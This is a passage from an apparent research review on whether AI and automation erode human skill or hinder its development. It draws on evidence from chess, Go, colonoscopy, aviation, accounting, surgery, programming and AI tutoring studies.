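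More recent work has turned to explanation. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested whether language models could explain engine moves using ideas that also applied to new positions. The models did poorly when simply asked to explain a move. Their scores nearly tripled when they first compared two moves and looked for properties that appeared after only one of them. The scoring was automatic, so it doesn't establish that a human reader would learn anything from the explanations.

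### Memorised openings, draws and cheating

Top players prepare their first 10 or 15 moves, as they did before engines. Players often complain that engines have turned the opening into a memory contest, but the evidence above doesn't measure how much this preparation has grown. A variant called Chess960 shuffles the starting position to make memorised openings useless, so it can show how far skill depends on familiarity, at least in machines. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a neural network that plays ordinary chess at a rating of 2750 but falls to near-amateur level at Chess960. Scoring professionals' Chess960 games over the years would show whether people have become better at positions they couldn't have prepared.

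The evidence that engines cause more draws is also weak. Carlsen drew 83 of the 125 games in his unbeaten run from 2018 to 2020, and all 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn. But Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov drew 40 of 48 games in their 1984–85 match, long before engines could have helped them. Better play should produce more draws anyway, because a player usually wins only if the opponent makes a mistake. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* proposes breaking ties in favour of the player whose moves gave up less advantage, as measured by an engine, which would give players another reason to imitate engines.

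Cheating is a clearer harm, because even a little engine help can greatly improve a player's results. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) simulated a cheat who takes an engine's move only at the most valuable moments. In games between programs set to the level of an ordinary club player, the best strategy scored about 0.91 points per game. Human cheats would do somewhat worse, because people more often waste an advantage. The simulation doesn't measure how many people cheat, but it shows why tournaments have to police even brief access to a phone. Undetected cheating would also make human play look more accurate than it is.

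### Human and engine teams

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer during the game. In 1998 he played a match this way against Veselin Topalov, whom he had recently beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid games. With computers they drew 3–3. The machines largely cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an open tournament for teams of humans and engines, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were skilled at running the programs and deciding which one to trust.

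Many people took "centaur" teams, in which a human and an engine play together, as a model for working with AI. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in conventional, centaur and engine-only tournaments. They concluded that AI made traditional chess ability obsolete as a competitive advantage and created new differences between players in its place.

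A person strengthens a human-engine team only by recognising when the engine is wrong, and people have been able to do this less often as engines have improved. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws, so the human contribution seldom wins a game.

Recent research focuses more on helping the human partner. An engine's best move can be bad advice for someone who won't find the right follow-up. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) proposes choosing advice based on how the person is likely to continue, and tests the idea on 20 club players.

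### Growing up with engines

By the end of centaur chess, people added little to the machine, but children still became very strong at playing unaided. In 1958 Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 years and 6 months, a record that lasted until 1991. The record had fallen to 12 years and 7 months by 2002, and was 12 years and 4 months when Bilalić and colleagues published their study. Records depend on a few prodigies and on how many qualifying tournaments they can enter, but by the early 2010s the average age of new grandmasters had also fallen and their number had risen.

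Data on move quality point the same way. The accuracy of the best under-20s jumped around 1999 and kept rising into the early 2010s. Strittmatter and colleagues found that players were peaking at younger ages, and that this shift was associated with when they were born rather than the year they played. We would expect this if computers and databases mainly helped people who had them while learning.

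*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* (Yamamura and Hayashi, 2024) found that in professional shogi, or Japanese chess, AI made winning rates decline faster with age and narrowed the gaps between players of the same age. Older professionals may not have lost skill, since their winning rates would also fall if younger players improved faster.

The most recent chess data are less encouraging. The accuracy of the best under-20s fell towards the end of the 2010s, then dropped sharply in 2020 and 2021, to below that of the best over-65s. The top 20 also became less accurate in those two years, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest faster time limits and online play during the pandemic as possible reasons. But these juniors were among the first to have had superhuman engines throughout their training, so their drop could also be an early sign of never-skilling. Scoring their games since 2021 would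 help distinguish these explanations.

Go's record is too short to show what happens when a generation trained with engines replaces the previous one. In chess, people who learned with computers from an early age reached a higher standard than their predecessors, and the best players maintained that standard for about a decade after engines had overtaken them all.

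## Do experienced professionals lose skill when AI does the work?

Tournaments keep Go and chess players practising unaided. Most professionals have no equivalent, so once a machine takes over part of their job, they may not do that part again until the machine fails.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why losing skill causes trouble in automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, yet has to take over when the process has gone wrong and needs more skill than usual.

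Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People recall quickly only what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned running it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way of knowing which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

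The argument also applies to research. A scientist whose agents run all the routine experiments will deal mainly with the ones the agents got wrong, and will have less recent experience of running experiments. But Bainbridge reasoned from a few earlier studies of operators and did not measure how much skill people lose or how fast.

### Why unaided performance might fall

People who do worse without AI may have lost the skill, in which case they would do worse however hard they tried. They may instead be trying less because they are used to having help, and would do as well as ever if they concentrated. Or the skill may have faded because nobody needs the task any more, as with working out square roots on paper. That loss is harmless unless the need comes back.

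Effort alone can have a large effect on unaided performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension, some of them with an AI assistant. When the researchers removed the assistant after 10 to 15 minutes, the people who had used it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic. The unaided group's extra practice may explain part of the gap, but the AI users' giving up more often suggests that people who have just had help are less willing to struggle. Researchers who find worse unaided performance after AI use therefore need to rule out lower effort before calling it deskilling.

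### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

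Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the schedule of a randomised trial determined which days the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations from the three months after, on days when it was off. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

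The study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In unaided examinations, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The random schedule doesn't rule out other causes for this difference, because it only began when the AI arrived. Anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. In one large change, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed places for people waiting for diagnostic examinations. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the patients,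 and the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. This is a weaker objection than the change in patients, because the figures cover only diagnostic examinations and screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

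Another figure in the paper adds to that worry. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed without it, even though most trials have found that AI raises detection. The doctors' own searching may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

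*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of what AI does to human judgement, lists further published objections. One is that the study's secondary measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is fairly weak for the average number of adenomas found per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about a fifth, similar to the drop in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, where the average hardly moved (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But doctors find few of these, and the data are compatible with a change of almost half in either direction.

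The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the difference between these drops could be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates lost the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression should also raise rates at the centres that started low, and detection fell at all four.

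Even if the fall is real and the AI caused it, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. As Osmani points out, it would be surprising if doctors with 27 years' experience had lost the ability to spot adenomas in three months. It would be even more surprising given that they were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling" in their title, but their explanation is closer to a change in habits. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

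van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, offer a more favourable reading that they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can count on the AI to flag growths may spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study has no measure of those other tasks, so it can't show whether anything improved in exchange.

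In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also agree with another group of critics that any loss could be greater for sessile serrated lesions, growths that are harder to spot and that the study did not count.

### Three years of AI in a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found no decline. It followed a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers paired similar patients from the two kinds of room, which left 4,712 examinations. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed them.

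Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors by their detection rate before AI. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations went on improving when they worked without AI, while the rest neither improved nor declined. The stronger doctors may have learned from the AI where to look, much as Go professionals learned from engines. But all the doctors used AI, so the study can't show how they would have developed without it.

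An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill these doctors. It also notes that the study covered one centre and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. It contrasts the study with the Polish one, mistakenly saying that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when the Polish study included only experienced ones.

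Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it, although the two groups were the same size. They suggest that the AI distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways nobody measured. That is plausible, but it would mean that the patients were imperfectly paired, which is a reason to be careful with the study's other comparisons too.

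The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were in their first months with a new tool, while the Japanese study covered three years, long enough for doctors to adjust. Both groups kept doing a large share of their examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to doctors who use it every time.

Larger studies have so far measured performance with the AI on. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, comparing 42 hospitals that had received AI devices with 97 controls. Detection rose among doctors of every skill level. Switching off the devices for a few weeks and comparing the two groups of hospitals would test deskilling much better than either the Polish or the Japanese study did.

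### Which flying skills fade

Pilots have worked with automation much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automated systems one at a time. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots could still fly by hand. Although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automated guidance switched off, they mostly held their course, height and speed, and their few errors were seldom serious. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. The table shows how many made a significant error when they navigated without the flight computer, or when an instrument failed and the usual warning didn't appear.

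| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold the assigned height with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning with faulty airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

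The pilots still knew how to operate the old navigation equipment. They made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next. When instruments were faulty, they nearly always said aloud that something was wrong, but often didn't work out what. The five pilots who never compared the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit all strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

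These results are a bad sign for research, which is more like navigating and diagnosing than handling the controls. In the judgement test, too, a vague sense that something is wrong helps but is not enough.

The pilots knew that someone was grading them, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The study therefore separates lost skill from lower effort better than the colonoscopy research does. But nobody tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they lost. They probably did lose some, since all 16 said they had practised navigating by radio beacon a great deal in training, and none practised it any more. Some of that loss may not matter, because flight computers had largely replaced this kind of navigation. Losing the ability to diagnose a faulty instrument would matter more, because pilots still need it when the warning system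 fails.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots can keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation does, and lose them if they stop paying attention to it. The correlations could also arise because attentive people daydream less and make fewer errors anyway. If Casner and colleagues are right, a researcher who works through an AI's reasoning will keep more skill than one who reads only the conclusion.

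### When a company switched off its accounting software

Employers rarely take automation away from people who have relied on it for years, but *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company that did. For over a decade, its accountants had used non-AI software to track how fixed assets such as equipment lose value. Finnish rules let a company record this loss in its accounts before claiming it for tax, so the two sets of figures have to be reconciled. The software did this automatically and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system that left most of the work to people.

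The accountants had trusted the old program so completely that they no longer knew everything it did. When the company chose the new system, the accountants couldn't say which features they needed. The company turned down a feature that seemed like a luxury but was needed to allocate the differences between the two sets of figures. Nobody made these allocations, so the balance sheet didn't add up, and the accountants didn't notice for at least a year.

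Lower effort can't explain this, since the accountants were working hard to make the new system function and the task clearly needed doing. But the evidence for lost skill is thin. The researchers interviewed 16 people, and only three of them, the manager and two accountants, had worked with both systems. One of the accountants had lost knowledge. The other had never done the work by hand, so her case is one of never-skilling. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) leaves this out when it reports that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

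The case shows more convincingly how long a loss of skill can stay hidden. The old program was reliable, the tax office had no complaints, and the accountants had no reason to suspect they couldn't have done the work themselves. In a later paper on accounting automation, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which people who rely on automation become complacent, pay less attention to what it does and whether its output is right, and then have to rely on it more. Both the workers and their managers may fail to notice.

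### Researchers and engineers

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests how well experienced researchers or engineers work unaided before and after they start using AI. Such tests are rare even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about skill retention only in the Polish study. The Japanese study should be counted as well.

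Surveys are much more common, but they measure what people feel. In one cited by Scientific American, 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In another, described in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (2025), office workers and other professionals said generative AI made their tasks seem mentally easier. That fits lower effort at least as well as lost skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times as they came to use AI more, and reports that their skills eroded. But it measured their confidence in solving problems and checking answers without AI, and people may feel less capable because they now compare themselves with a machine.

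*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rani and others that tested checking directly, by having people verify claims with AI over several weeks. The AI helped them while it was on. Their unaided accuracy at the start of a session did not detectably improve over the weeks, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined. The experiment had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could be responsible. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people become better judges of AI output just by working alongside it.

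In an experiment by Anthropic, software engineers who used AI learned less about the code they had written, but this concerns learning new skills rather than losing old ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people who work with AI often achieve more with it and may be less capable when they work without it. It describes the evidence for the second claim as weak and adds that meta-analyses of earlier technologies suggest the opposite.

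### How fast skills fade and return

The best figures on how fast people lose skill come from those who stopped practising. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues conclude that people can keep a well-learned physical skill with occasional practice, but need frequent practice to keep mental skills, however well they learned them.

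Flying rules reflect this difference. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight in clear conditions. Flying by instruments, which takes more thought, requires practice within the past six months.

These periods don't transfer directly to research. Mengelkoch's pilots had only just learned to fly by instruments, whereas a senior researcher has had decades of practice. Researchers who delegate to AI also seldom stop practising completely. They still read results and argue about them, and the Japanese doctors show that people who keep doing part of their work unaided can maintain their skill for three years. Rarely used skills, such as recognising an unusual kind of failure, are probably at greater risk.

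There is even less evidence about how quickly skills come back. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he seemed to have forgotten them. Professional skills are probably also faster to relearn than to learn, but relearning a list is much simpler than regaining the judgement to run a research project.

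The Finnish accountants were managing the work by hand again within about two years, though the researchers didn't time their recovery or test how well they did the work. The accountants studied the regulations, took courses and wrote manuals together. They also had help that others might lack. They could still open the old program to compare their calculations with its past results, and they could hire its makers, who had kept the expertise, for the hardest cases.

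Budzyń and colleagues stopped counting after three months, so they can't say whether the Polish doctors' detection rate recovered. A hospital could test for recovery by turning its AI off for two months and tracking detection weekly. If the rate returned to normal within days, the doctors had probably been making less effort, whereas a slow climb would suggest they were relearning a skill.

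## Do newcomers still become experts when AI does the tasks that taught them?

The Polish doctors and the airline pilots learned their work before a machine took over part of it. People who enter a field afterward may never learn that part.

A doctoral student's first project is usually small, and the supervisor could often do it faster. Suppose a student spends three weeks working out why two sets of measurements disagree, and finds that one instrument needed longer to warm up. The field gains almost nothing, but the student has learned to suspect that kind of fault, has believed a wrong explanation for two weeks, and has heard from the supervisor which check would have settled the matter on the first day. If an AI finds the fault in a minute, the student saves three weeks but misses this training.

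Psychologists distinguish performance, how well people do while they practise, from learning, what remains after a delay or in new conditions. Fan (2026) points out in the review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that one can rise without the other. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use "desirable difficulties" for things that make practice feel harder but help the learning last, such as recalling an answer from memory or finding one's own mistakes. If AI takes over these parts of a task, people may produce better work but learn less from it. Some chores, such as formatting references, probably teach very little.

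### Surgeons who watched the robot

Open surgery usually takes four hands, so a resident (a surgeon in training) has to take part. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who leads much of a prostate operation with a senior surgeon's guidance, then lets a junior colleague sew the last stitches. Six months later, she attends the same kind of operation with a surgical robot. The senior surgeon controls the robot's four arms from a console and can do the whole procedure alone. The resident will be lucky to operate for 15 minutes out of four hours, and if she slips, he can take back control by tapping a screen.

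The surgical robot made the trainee's help optional, as a research agent can, although it is not an AI and makes no decisions. Beane spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals and studied how surgeons learned at 13 more. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), he says that residents got 10 to 20 times less practice in robotic surgery than in open surgery, and that many qualified to use the robot without crucial skills. They also learned less from the practice they did get, because senior surgeons corrected them constantly and in front of everyone.

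A minority of trainees became competent anyway. According to Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018), they did three things that their hospitals didn't officially approve of. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training. They rehearsed on simulators and with videos of operations. They also found ways to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, for example by moving to departments where the senior surgeons were less skilled with the robot and so more willing to let them try. Beane does not recommend this as a system. It produced narrow specialists, and too few of them to meet demand.

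Beane's study was fieldwork rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish how far the average resident fell behind, or whether residents caught up in their first years as surgeons. There is also evidence that machines can teach surgery. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials with 281 medical students who had never operated. In one, students with an AI tutor did about as well as students with a human expert, and in another the AI-tutored students did better. But Beane's residents already had expert teachers. They needed more chances to operate, which a better tutor doesn't provide.

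Beane describes a similar problem at an investment bank studied by Callen Anthony of New York University. When algorithms began helping to value companies, the bank increasingly had junior analysts pull raw reports and pass them to senior partners, who interpreted them. This saved the partners' time and kept beginners' mistakes away from clients. One group ignored the new arrangement and kept its juniors working beside the partners. The group was slower and made errors that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned to manage a whole valuation. They also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes valued the same company billions of dollars apart. The bank might never have found this out if the juniors had only fetched reports.

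### An hour with an unfamiliar programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps with a new task. They gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as counting seconds while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant, which would write the complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts.

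The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, which ran the study. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap that size is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be chance.

The largest gap on the quiz was in questions about bugs. Engineers without AI typically hit three errors while coding, compared with one for those with AI, and had to resolve them alone. Some of these errors, such as passing Trio the wrong kind of object, forced people to understand concepts later tested in the quiz. Using AI may therefore hinder people from developing debugging skills, which they most need for checking its work.

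Some AI users learned as much as people without AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and identified six ways of working.

| How the engineer used AI | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
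| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to check the code or fix bugs | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, level with those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are small, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able. Extra time spent typing doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it in.

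The experiment covered only one short task, so it is limited evidence about how expertise develops over a career. More than half of the engineers had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to programming. They were told to work as fast as possible and received $150 regardless of their score. Someone who needed Trio for the next year's work might have asked more questions. The engineers took the quiz within minutes of the task, and nobody checked what they remembered a month later. Losses like this could add up over hundreds of tasks, or people could learn what they missed the first time a serious bug forces them to.

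Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that write code with hardly any conversation. In their pilot studies, about a third of participants on the first recruitment platform used AI when they weren't supposed to, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch platforms and record people's screens. If a laboratory only asks its trainees to work unaided, many of them may use AI anyway.

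### High practice scores, low exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar ones. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor based on the same model, whose instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes and told it to give hints but never the whole answer.

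The table gives the control group's average scores and the scores that the researchers' estimates imply for the other two groups.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor with safeguards | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch. They found no clear sign that its mistakes had taught pupils bad mathematics. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent most often, it was right only about half the time. But when it tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, pupils did much worse on that problem and not detectably worse on the matching exam question.

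The tutor's safeguards prevented the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than the control group, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. They believed they had done better, and users of the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse. The head of a laboratory could likewise overestimate how much newcomers are learning by judging them on work they did with AI, or by asking them.

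A similar effect may be occurring outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them, and their later scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes could have contributed, but a general decline in ability or motivation would not explain why unsupervised scores rose.

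### When students learned more with AI

University students did better in exams when they had AI tools designed by their own instructors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covers 55 classes and 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor built whatever they thought would help their students, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which got them a term later. Some instructors made AI coaches that answered questions with questions, and others had students interview simulated clients. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

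Scores in exams taken without AI, typically supervised and on paper, rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and 0.26 in the analysis of classes. A gain of that size would lift an average student above roughly 60% of their classmates. The result covers full university terms, rather than an hour or a few sessions.

However, the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Instructors who redesigned a course for the trial may also have taught it with more care, which could explain part of the gain. The trial was too small to show which of the many designs worked. One instructor reported that fewer students came to office hours, and OpenAI's research teams had noticed a similar drop in requests for human help. But exam scores rose across the trial as a whole, so such a drop is poor evidence that people are learning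 less.

Students can also learn from an ordinary chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI averaged about 63.5%, against 56.3% for the rest. A week later the gap had narrowed to about 54% against 50%, and the students who had been allowed to use AI also wrote better essays unaided.

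Most of the AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. The 9% who mostly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. This group was only a handful of students, and they chose to use AI this way, but the pattern matches what Shen and Tamkin saw among engineers.

These two experiments had opposite overall results, even though both used GPT-4o and the same time limit. One likely reason is that Contractor and Reyes told students their main task was to learn and based their pay on performance, while Shen and Tamkin told engineers to finish quickly and paid them a flat fee. The subject may also matter, since a clear explanation can teach someone what carbon capture is, but people may have to get stuck on bugs to become good at fixing them. Research involves both kinds of learning, but the kind that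 comes from getting stuck is harder to replace with reading.

AI tutors have also compared well with human teaching. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) studied 165 pupils in British secondary schools to test a model trained for teaching. Pupils did at least as well with it as with human tutors, though a human expert checked every message before it was sent and changed little or nothing in 76% of them. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes a randomised trial in which undergraduates learned more physics in less time from an AI tutor than in an active-learning class.

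All these students were learning material that somebody already understood and that their teachers could write an exam on. None of the trials tested whether AI helps people develop research taste.

### Who still hires beginners?

Newcomers can learn at work only if someone hires them. Fan cites two early studies that found less hiring of junior staff where companies use AI. In the better-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large American payroll company. In their August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

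AI may not be the main cause of the decline. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that hit a whole company, but a company that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first, especially in occupations where it had hired too many people. The decline also began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have handed much work to AI. However, it was concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks rather than help with them, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

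The other study, by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, compares companies that adopted AI with those that didn't. This gives better evidence of AI's effect, but early adopters may have been changing in other ways too.

Neither study is about research posts, and doctoral places depend more on grants and university budgets than on a company's wage bill. But the incentive is similar, since a supervisor who can have an agent run an analysis overnight has less reason to wait a month for a first-year student to do it. Economists whom Fan cites have begun to model how automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire tacit knowledge. An employer who keeps those tasks for beginners pays for the slower work and may then lose the trained person to a competitor.

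### Junior scientists

The case that AI is holding back young scientists rests largely on studies of people other than young scientists. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that relying too much on AI may deskill scientists, especially junior ones. Their evidence includes Shen and Tamkin's study of engineers and a study of how readily younger people let AI think for them. Lin and Sohail, in *Recalibrating Academic Expertise in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that scientists have always become experts by reviewing literature, writing code and designing studies. They fear that a researcher could use AI to produce sophisticated-looking study designs without being able to spot a basic flaw in them. They also expect some benefits, particularly for people without a helpful supervisor, who could get feedback in seconds instead of weeks. Neither paper measures what doctoral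 students can do without AI.

Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist, who studies how hard problems are for computers, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write a paper on a theorem over eight rounds of instructions. The theorist noticed that the AI had left out relevant earlier work and had made a false assumption in a lemma, a minor result on which the main proof relied. Emami and colleagues think the process would probably have failed, or produced a misleading paper, without an expert in charge. The theorist had presumably learned to spot such errors by writing proofs, and a student who has always had AI draft them might not learn to.

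Competitive programmers may be a better guide to young researchers than school pupils, because they are ambitious and have ratings that track their skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for a style of practice that suggests reliance on AI. According to Fan, this style went with smaller skill gains among people who seemed to use AI as a substitute for their own work, but not among those who used it as a complement. The study infers AI use from how people practised and doesn't establish that AI caused the difference.

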